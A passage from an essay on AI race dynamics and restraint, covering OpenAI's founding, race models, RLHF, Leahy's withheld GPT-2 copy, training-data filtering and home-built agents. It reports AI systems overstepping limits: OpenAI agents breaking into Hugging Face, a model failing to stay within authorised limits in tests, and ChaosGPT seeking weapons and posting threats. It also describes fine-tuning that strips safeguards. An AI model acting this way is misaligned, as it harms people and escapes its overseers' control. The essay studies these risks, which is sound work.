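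The absence of a disaster is not much evidence for Yudkowsky's bet either. Suppose one person had put the chance of OpenCog causing a disaster at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000. The pessimist would still have given survival a 90 percent chance, and the optimist 99.99 percent, so survival favours the optimist by a factor of only about 1.1. OpenCog's slow progress is better evidence that Yudkowsky had judged its prospects correctly, but the institute did not have that evidence when it helped pay for the project in 2008.

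## OpenAI: building it because someone else would

Yudkowsky could defend his institute's support for OpenCog by predicting that the project would fail. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, expected somebody to succeed in building AGI, and they wanted to do it themselves.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, an email that appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the best-known AGI laboratory, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, pay them roughly as a start-up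 would, and use a nonprofit to make the technology belong to the world.

OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit laboratory, with Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, which came out in a lawsuit Musk later brought against the company.

Armstrong's friend thought he could do no harm because he would probably fail. Altman's reasoning suits people who may well succeed, and it depends on three claims:

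- Somebody will build powerful AI whatever this group does.
- This group would handle it more safely than whoever would otherwise get there first.
- Its arrival would not make everyone else hurry, or at least not enough to cancel the benefit.

In 2021 former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded another laboratory, Anthropic, on much the same argument. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to others, who by then included OpenAI.

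Whether a more careful newcomer reduces the total risk can depend on whether it makes Google hurry, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Google on its own would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A newcomer has a 30 percent chance of getting there first, and if it did, its chance of causing a disaster would be 5 percent. If Google carries on as before, the total risk falls to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5 percent. But if competition leads Google to cut corners, and its own risk rises to 13 percent, the total becomes 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 13 = 10.6 percent, which is slightly higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

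### Could anyone have stopped it?

Restraint can be useful even if it only delays a technology. A ten-year delay would have given safety researchers ten more years to work, so Altman might have done better to ask how much delay was possible and what its downsides would be.

Altman and Musk did not try very hard to find out whether AI could be stopped. In June 2015 they were also discussing a letter about regulation. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that Altman suggested holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way, then publishing it with a message saying that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied "Agree on all". The letter might have achieved nothing, but the belief that nobody can stop AI becomes partly self-fulfilling if the people best placed to argue for limits build a laboratory first.

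Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in 2022 that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down far too quickly. She pointed out that the world leaves many valuable technologies undeveloped, or develops them much more slowly than it could, because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include:

- **Vaccines.** The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
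- **Human genetics.** Very different countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, without any explicit agreement between them. China imprisoned a scientist who used gene editing on babies.
- **Recombinant DNA.** The early researchers in this field, which joins genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium on their own work, and then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

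Grace also noticed how slowly people develop valuable things that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

Her colleagues then studied individual cases. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

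These examples are good evidence that a large incentive does not make a technology inevitable, but weaker evidence that people would hold back from AI. The benefits of a cooler climate would be spread over the whole world, so no company can collect them, whereas a company with a slightly better AI can sell it at once. It is also fairly clear when somebody has cloned a person, but AI improves in small steps, most of them useful and harmless. Nobody knows which step will be the dangerous one, so a laboratory would have to stop while the next step still looked profitable.

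*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop a finished technology from spreading. Copying a technology is easier than inventing one, which takes skilled people, money and a supportive culture. Countries that flout international rules rarely attract all three. If that is right, restraint was more likely to work in 2015, when nobody knew how to build a general system, than it has been since OpenAI and its rivals showed that large language models work.

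### When a rival is a reason to build

Even if a rival is going to build AI, that does not mean one should build it too. Grace explored this with some simple games. In the first, two players each decide whether to build. Building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build, as in an ordinary arms race.

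Grace then added a chance of disaster if anybody builds, in which both players lose 10 units. Call that chance *p*. The best move now depends on the rival:

- If the rival holds back, building yields 9 − 20*p* on average, and holding back yields 0. A player should build only if *p* is below 45 percent.
- If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10*p*, and holding back yields −10. A player should build if *p* is below 90 percent.

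At Grace's figure of 50 percent, each player should do whatever the other does, so both will build unless they trust each other to stop.

She invented the numbers, and extinction would be a loss of more than ten times the cost of development. If a disaster meant losing 1,000 units instead of 10, a player with a cautious rival should hold back whenever the risk was above about 0.9 percent. But if the rival was already building, the player should still build at any risk below 90 percent, because in this game one builder is as likely to cause a disaster as two. Altman's argument therefore depends heavily on Google's being certain to build. If Google might have stopped in return for others staying out, talking to Google was the better plan.

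A developer who builds AGI can still choose how much effort to put into safety. In a more detailed model by Grace, a careful developer faces a rival who puts everything into speed, and half of the careful developer's safety work also protects the rival's system. An AI without adequate safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. Putting everything into safety reduces the careful developer's chance of being first from 50 percent to zero, but with these numbers it is still the best choice, because making the winner safer is worth more than winning. Grace acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the assumptions, but it suggests that Altman could have acted on his worry about Google in another way, by doing safety research that Google could use.

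### Was OpenAI safer than the alternative?

OpenAI's founders planned to be different. In *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, Brockman hopes to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI itself later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts were to refer to this rule.

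OpenAI did not stay neutral, because a laboratory that wants to build AGI before Google has to keep up with Google. By early 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was losing. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that joining Tesla was its only hope of rivalling Google, and even then the chance was small. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, according to Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026). Musk complained in 2020 that Microsoft had captured the company. That October, in an email quoted by Internal Tech Emails, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars".

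The board turned out to have less power than the 2015 plan suggested. In November 2023 it fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The board had not accused him of releasing something dangerous, so this did not directly test the bylaw he had described. But if the board could not enforce his dismissal, it would probably also struggle to block a profitable product.

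Musk's lawsuit didn't settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that he had sought $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted this two days later. Mondaq's Chinese-language account of the case, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, explains that under the verdict form, jurors were not to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises if they found the claims too late. By August Musk had asked for a final judgment that he could appeal, and the two sides were in mediation over his remaining claims, which concern competition.

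His companies brought a separate suit in Texas over Apple's use of ChatGPT. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* (2026) reported that they had settled with Apple in September. On 21 October they were still fighting OpenAI's attempt to end the case, according to Koenig's *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (2026).

The features that were supposed to make OpenAI safer, its neutrality and its nonprofit board, weakened as it tried to keep up. This doesn't prove that OpenAI is less safe than Google would have been on its own, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Altman had never sent his email.

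### How a race wears down safety

Two years before Altman's email, Stuart Armstrong had worked out why this might happen. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
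- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

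The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A's capability is 1.5, team B's is 1.1, and enmity is 1. B considers A's success as bad as a disaster, so it is willing to drop every precaution and score 1.1. To stay ahead, A must limit its safety level to 0.4. A wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

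With enmity at 0.5, A can raise its safety level to 0.8. If B lets A win, B gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average. To win instead, B would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which would give it slightly less, so it has no reason to try. The chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. With *μ* = 2, the results are:

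| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

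More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and his colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard AI was and so couldn't tell how well placed they were to build it. Laboratories now publish their models' scores on the same tests, so each knows roughly how far ahead or behind it is.

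The model's implications for OpenAI are discouraging. If Google had been the only team, it would have had no competitive reason to cut precautions, but a second team creates one. The founders also seem to have had high enmity. In a 2017 message to Musk, Sutskever described him as worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Someone who thinks a rival's success would mean dictatorship has reason to accept a lot of risk to prevent it.

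OpenAI's founders and staff went on to start more teams, including Anthropic and, in March 2023, Musk's xAI. That July, Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as racing each other to build a superintelligence, although both said they feared that AI could wipe out humanity. With *μ* = 2, enmity at 1 and every capability known, going from two teams to four raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 61 percent. The exact figures mean little, since nobody knows the real *μ*.

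However, the model leaves out the best part of OpenAI's case. It gives all teams the same attitude to risk, so a newcomer cannot be more careful by temperament. It also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If Google lacked the knowledge to make its AI safe, it would still have been dangerous without rivals, and a rival that did useful safety research might have helped.

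Somebody in the discussion *AI arms race* objected that precautions need not slow a team down, because an AI may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. A customer will not pay for a robot that keeps breaking things. That gives companies a reason to fix failures customers can see, but much less reason to look for those that appear only when the system is far more powerful. Another suggestion was to add to the model a government regulator that could penalise a team for cutting precautions even when customers don't notice.

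### When safety research helps the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most successful safety research to come out of OpenAI, may also have sped up the race. In RLHF, people choose which of two answers they prefer. Researchers train one model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the first model scores highly. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 and which, as Infobae notes, set off the boom in generative AI.

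Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and defends his decision to do so in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He thinks the simplest plausible ways to align an AI (make it pursue what people want) involve people judging what it does, so researchers needed to learn how well this works and where it fails. He does not claim that all RLHF research is beneficial, and says work should count as alignment work only if it addresses a real alignment problem.

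Christiano responds to the charge that RLHF sped up AI by arguing that leaving models clumsy would have slowed progress only for a while. People would have underestimated the models, and when they realised their mistake, a rush of investment would have made the change more abrupt. Others would probably have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially useful. OpenAI's ChatGPT team already had a strong interest in reinforcement learning.

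This is Altman's argument applied to a technique instead of a laboratory. It is more convincing here because many engineers could have thought of the technique, while far fewer people could have founded a second DeepMind. A company with a capable but hard-to-control chatbot has an obvious reason to ask people which answers they like.

Critics and defenders also disagreed about how much AI investment RLHF had caused. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought it wasn't crazy to attribute $10 billion of investment to ChatGPT, and guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. That would make ChatGPT responsible for 2 to 5 percent. RLHF's share must be smaller, because the underlying model was far stronger than those in earlier chatbots, and training it on answers written by people would have achieved some of the same effect. If RLHF accounted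 for a quarter of ChatGPT's success, it was responsible for 0.5 to 1.25 percent of the investment.

That figure seems too low for the harm, if there was any. Every large technology company also learned from ChatGPT what a rival could do, and in Armstrong's model this kind of information makes teams less careful. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had been slow to offer it to the public. Christiano may be right that RLHF changed little in the long run, but a laboratory that justifies its existence by safety has to consider the downside of making its products easier to sell, even when its researchers are sincere.

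### The pledges and pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to how the leading team behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team with a small lead adds only a little safety. The policy is reasonable for a company that believes its rivals will continue regardless, but if every company adopts it, none would pause in a close race.

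In September Amodei tried to change the race with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

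Armstrong and his colleagues had suggested that friendlier teams might agree to take more precautions than they would in an unrestrained race. Evaluators could make such an agreement easier to trust by checking whether each company kept to it, but letting evaluators in does not oblige a company to slow down.

OpenAI did stop some of its work that year. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In late September it paused training again. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

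OpenAI was founded on the belief that nobody could stop AI, yet it stopped parts of its own work, at some commercial cost and with no guarantee that its rivals would do the same. Those decisions are evidence that a laboratory can choose to stop despite competition. They are much weaker evidence that the industry could agree to a long halt, because OpenAI acted only after its own systems had misbehaved. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company could overrule that judgement.

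## The student who copied GPT-2 and did not release it

OpenAI had held back a model before its pauses in 2026. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that OpenAI was worried about malicious uses, including spam, fake accounts and false news. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could copy the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give people time to discuss what researchers should publish. Many journalists and Twitter users thought the decision was a publicity stunt.

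That June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had made his own copy of the full model and would release it on 1 July. A week later he changed his mind. He publicly explained both decisions, unlike most builders who decide to hold back.

### A home-made GPT-2

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described how he copied GPT-2. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, and when he started he had never used a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, or Google's TPUs, chips designed for training such networks. Google lent him TPUs free through a programme for researchers that required no formal qualifications. Whenever he ran short of computing power, he told the programme's staff, who usually gave him more. He ended up with a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's, and trained the model on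 it for about a week. He worked on the project for around 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent €600 to €800 of his own money on other cloud services.

OpenAI had not published its training code or all of its settings, so Leahy had to guess some of the settings. He gathered his own training text from newer links on Reddit. He also used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers during training, because the usual one did not fit in the chips' memory.

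These differences mattered a great deal. With OpenAI's help, he compared the two models on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, and published the results in *Addendum* (2019). The scores appear to be perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
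|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous for generating text as even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He had announced it without testing it properly, assuming it matched GPT-2 because he had similar code and the same amount of hardware as OpenAI. He had also let test data mix with training data, and the samples he showed people came from a version about halfway through training.

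Armstrong's friend expected to fail and concluded that he was harmless, whereas Leahy wrongly thought he had succeeded. Leahy believed that he had found the faults in his copy and could easily fix them, so the weak copy did not prove that he couldn't make a strong one.

### The argument that changed his mind

On 6 June, Leahy published an essay of about 11,000 words making his case for release. He argued, among other things, that the technology might push people to deal with misinformation online, and he asked anyone who disagreed to get in touch and convince him. On 13 June he published his reversal, "The Hacker Learns to Trust".

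OpenAI did so almost at once. A LessWrong discussion of the reversal, *the hacker learns to trust*, quotes Leahy's account of an hour-long conversation with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. They were respectful, and Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model. Leahy came away with a lot to think about, but he still wasn't convinced he should hold it back.

Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. The argument that persuaded him was about precedent and hardly depended on GPT-2. At some point somebody will create a truly dangerous system, and researchers will need accepted safety norms before then. But careers and market share depend on being first, so a researcher who delays a release to check it may lose out to one who doesn't. Ridicule from colleagues gives researchers even less reason to wait. Leahy concluded that researchers should respect one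 another's safety concerns, even mistaken ones. Releasing a copy of a model that OpenAI had withheld over such concerns would have disregarded them.

This argument holds even if the model isn't dangerous, and Leahy's wasn't. But that also made his decision a fairly easy test of restraint. One commenter called the decision purely symbolic, since releasing a copy that bad would have harmed nobody. By the time Leahy gave up the release, he also had much less to gain from it. Someone whose copy had matched GPT-2 would have found it harder to hold back.

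Commenters also disagreed about whether the argument or the attention had changed Leahy's mind. One thought he would have released the model out of spite if strangers on the message board 4chan had made the same points with insults. The discussion's author answered that an hour with friendly, prestigious people at OpenAI had not changed his mind, and that he had also replied seriously to snide comments. Both the argument and the attention probably played a part. Yudkowsky had complained that an AGI researcher who says he isn't ready loses standing, but Leahy gained standing by deciding not to release the model.

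The student also got advice because he made a public announcement. One commenter thought he should have emailed OpenAI privately first, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to the student if the student had kept the matter private. A builder who works quietly may never hear the argument that would have changed his mind.

### What the restraint changed

By the time Leahy decided to withhold the full-sized copy, he had already published his code, instructions for assembling the training text, and a model slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released by then. He kept back the full-sized copy's trained weights, which he thought might save somebody some computing power in building a better model.

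In August two master's students released a copy of their own. In *OpenGPT-2* they reported that they had no previous experience with language models. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, and that their success showed it wasn't. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* valued the free Google computing they used at $50,000. OpenAI released the full model in November.

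The replacement chance *r* was therefore about as high as it can be. Even if Leahy's copy had worked, withholding it would have delayed public access to such a model by less than two months, so his restraint did almost nothing to prevent harm from GPT-2.

Leahy had hoped to set an example, but the record on that is not encouraging either, since the two students released their weights within about ten weeks. There was at least some discussion. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a debate among AI researchers, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, about publishing potentially dangerous results. Leahy's case is better evidence about the dissuasion effect *d*, since it shows that a capable, determined builder with a release date can be talked out of releasing in a week, at least when he has asked to be.

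### The unilateralist's curse

The two students did not have to be careless or selfish to upset OpenAI's plan. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step, and some estimates are too high. If the step is a bad idea, the person who overrates it most may take it anyway, however many others judge it correctly. In one of their examples, many people could have brought rabbits to Australia for hunting, and in 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two.

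The arithmetic is the same as for a thousand amateurs who each run a small risk of causing a disaster. If each of *N* builders has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 builders each have a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. With 100 builders, it is over 99 percent. To lower the overall chance for 20 builders to 5 percent, each would have to reduce their chance of error to about 0.26 percent.

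Dissuading one of the 20 builders at random only lowers the total chance of a release from 64 to 62 percent. Leahy was a better person to talk to, because he had already announced that he would release his model. If one builder is certain to go ahead, stopping him lowers the chance from 100 to 62 percent, which is a large improvement but still leaves a release more likely than not.

As with the amateurs, the total is lower if the builders' mistakes are linked. If all 20 rely on the same argument, it could be as low as 5 percent. For builders who read the same papers and forums, the total is probably somewhere in between.

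Bostrom and his colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do it.

- **Talk first.** People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Leahy did this by publishing his case and inviting replies. It doesn't always produce agreement, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.
- **Correct for being the most optimistic.** A builder can ask what it would mean if he turned out to be the only one willing to go ahead. It would mean that everyone else had judged the idea to be worse, so he has probably overrated it. In one of the paper's examples, a person acting alone should go ahead if his estimate of the value is above 0. With two people, each should require at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.
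- **Defer to the group.** A builder can follow a law, a custom or a majority vote while continuing to disagree with it. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". If a vote is impractical, he can imagine how it would go.

Leahy ended up close to the third. He wrote that he still stood by most of his original essay, but he went along with OpenAI's decision.

An imagined vote might have favored releasing the model, though. By his own account, many of the people who responded, maybe a majority, fully supported the release. The result depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that counting only those able to act can skew the vote, because people who thought the action a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. Somebody who decided early on that copying GPT-2 was unwise would not have spent 200 hours learning how.

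Another, more basic objection is that deferring to the group can block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Much scientific and social progress also came from people whose contemporaries opposed them.

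Bostrom and his colleagues reply that people may remember the brave dissenters who were right and forget the ones who did damage. They also suggest that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have favoured Ellsberg. They accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when most people were too deferential. Science now rewards originality and being first, so they expect the curse to be a bigger problem there than it used to be.

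The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something. If 20 people each have a veto over a beneficial release, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, somebody will block it 64 percent of the time. This is a problem for Leahy's norm of respecting safety concerns even when they turn out to be wrong. The problem is less serious if an objection only delays the release for further testing, which is mostly what he asked for, than if it stops the release for good.

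### EleutherAI's case for release

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes as a grassroots collective working to open-source AI research. In July 2021 he discussed its new model, GPT-J, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038*. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters, four times as many as the GPT-2 he had held back. The following year EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, and Leahy co-wrote the accompanying paper.

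EleutherAI argued that safety research needed such models. A researcher who can only send questions to a company's model sees only its answers. With the weights, she can examine its internals, retrain it, and test whether a safeguard survives. Most academic groups could not afford to train a large model themselves. EleutherAI also argued that releasing its models would add little danger, because well-funded organisations could already build their own.

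Goertzel had made a similar case for open AGI, but EleutherAI's version was easier to defend because its models were well behind the best private ones. Criminals who could get round the controls on a stronger commercial model could have got better text from it, while researchers gained access they would not otherwise have had. The argument weakens as open models catch up. By 2025 they typically trailed closed ones by only six to twelve months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

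Leahy's work at EleutherAI seems consistent with the precedent he set in 2019. He had asked for time to evaluate models before release, not for permanent secrecy, and EleutherAI was mostly training its own models rather than publishing one whose makers had asked others to wait. It is harder to say whether EleutherAI would have stopped if another laboratory had objected.

After agreeing in 2019 to wait before publishing one model, he became much more cautious about the technology as a whole. The biographical entry *Connor Leahy* records that he founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and led it until 2026. He now campaigns against anyone building superintelligence and is US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from it.

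### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

EleutherAI also worked on making open models less dangerous. A company that keeps its model private can monitor what people ask and refuse some requests. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on new examples. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning will remove most safeguards that developers add after the main training, because the knowledge is still in the model and the safeguards only make it harder to reach.

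In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, using biology related to biological weapons as the test case. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their training text and some added safeguards.

They filtered the text in up to two stages. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strong filter deleted any document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. The weak filter did the same in that phase, but for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), it passed the flagged documents to a small language model, which kept those that looked harmless.

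The results, in percent of questions answered correctly, were as follows. Guessing would score about 25 on each test.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, options not shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the second biology test, which makes it harder to pick an answer by elimination. They lost very little general knowledge.

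O'Brien and his colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on papers about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden topics. It quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

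A filtered model can still use a relevant passage if somebody pastes it into the conversation. Circuit breaking helped with that, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with pasted passages. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so anyone able to start it could afford to continue. The researchers think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material than running the fine-tuning, and note that the dataset and tests they used had cost their creators over $200,000. The models were small, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

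A later experiment suggests that the resistance depends heavily on how one measures it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters, then measured how much medical text the model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 100,000 tokens, about the length of one novel. When training also included occasional steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, the figure rose to 2.09 million tokens, or about twenty novels. The models, subject and test all differed from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the results don't contradict each other. But a model can keep failing a specialist exam long after it has relearned to predict ordinary text on the subject.

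Filtering training data can also make a model harder to control. Alec Radford, who had talked to Leahy on OpenAI's behalf in 2019, later co-wrote *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which studied removing individual words or pieces of words instead of whole documents. The paper found that models filtered this way learned to refuse dangerous questions at least as well as unfiltered ones. Models trained with whole documents removed had trouble telling what to refuse and turned down harmless requests too.

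For a small group training its own model, filtering is an attractive form of harm reduction. O'Brien and his colleagues published their code, and the filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation. It took a larger share of machine time, about a day and a half on 80 chips, compared with five days on 128 chips for one training run. Training is the expensive part, and a computing contract worth $476,000 covered all their runs. Such costs keep falling, but few hobbyists train a model of this size from scratch.

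Most independent builders start with a model that somebody else has trained, so they cannot filter its training data. They can only choose a model whose makers did. This safeguard requires no skill from them, which is rare among the measures proposed since 2001. The mitigation effect *m* then depends on the few organisations that train and release the models, and on whether builders prefer a filtered model to a more capable one.

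Filtering also addresses only one kind of danger. It makes a model less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, but it doesn't reduce toxic language or a willingness to obey harmful requests, which don't depend on specialised facts. It doesn't correct a badly chosen goal either. A model trained without virology papers can still delete its owner's files if he gives it access to them and careless instructions.

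## OpenClaw and other home-built agents

Most independent builders in 2026 connect an existing model to their own email, files and accounts and let it act for them. When this goes wrong, the damage is far smaller than in the disasters Armstrong had in mind, but such failures have already happened many times, so we can learn from them.

### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 work towards a goal without a person typing every prompt. The program prompted the model for a step, carried it out, fed the result back, and repeated. By default the user had to approve each step, but an optional "continuous mode" removed this requirement. Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops or strayed from its task.

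The next month, an anonymous user switched on continuous mode and gave the program five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. This version, ChaosGPT, searched the web for powerful weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and posted threats on Twitter, but got no further. Safety advice would not have helped, because its maker had asked for a disaster, presumably as a stunt. The public was safe because GPT-4 in a loop could not do much, and models have improved a great deal since.

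Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under another name. It spread in January 2026, and by early March it had about 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The owner sends the agent messages from a chat app on his phone, much as he would text an assistant. Behind the chat are five parts:

- **A loop.** A program called the gateway runs on the owner's computer. It sends the conversation to a language model, usually one hosted by a company such as Anthropic, carries out the action the model picks, and sends back the result. Scheduled jobs can start the loop when nobody has written anything.
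- **Tools.** These let the agent run commands, change files, browse the web and send messages.
- **Memory.** The model itself remembers nothing between sessions, so the agent keeps notes in text files and reads them back. One of them, the "soul" file, describes the agent's personality. The default version invites the agent to update it.
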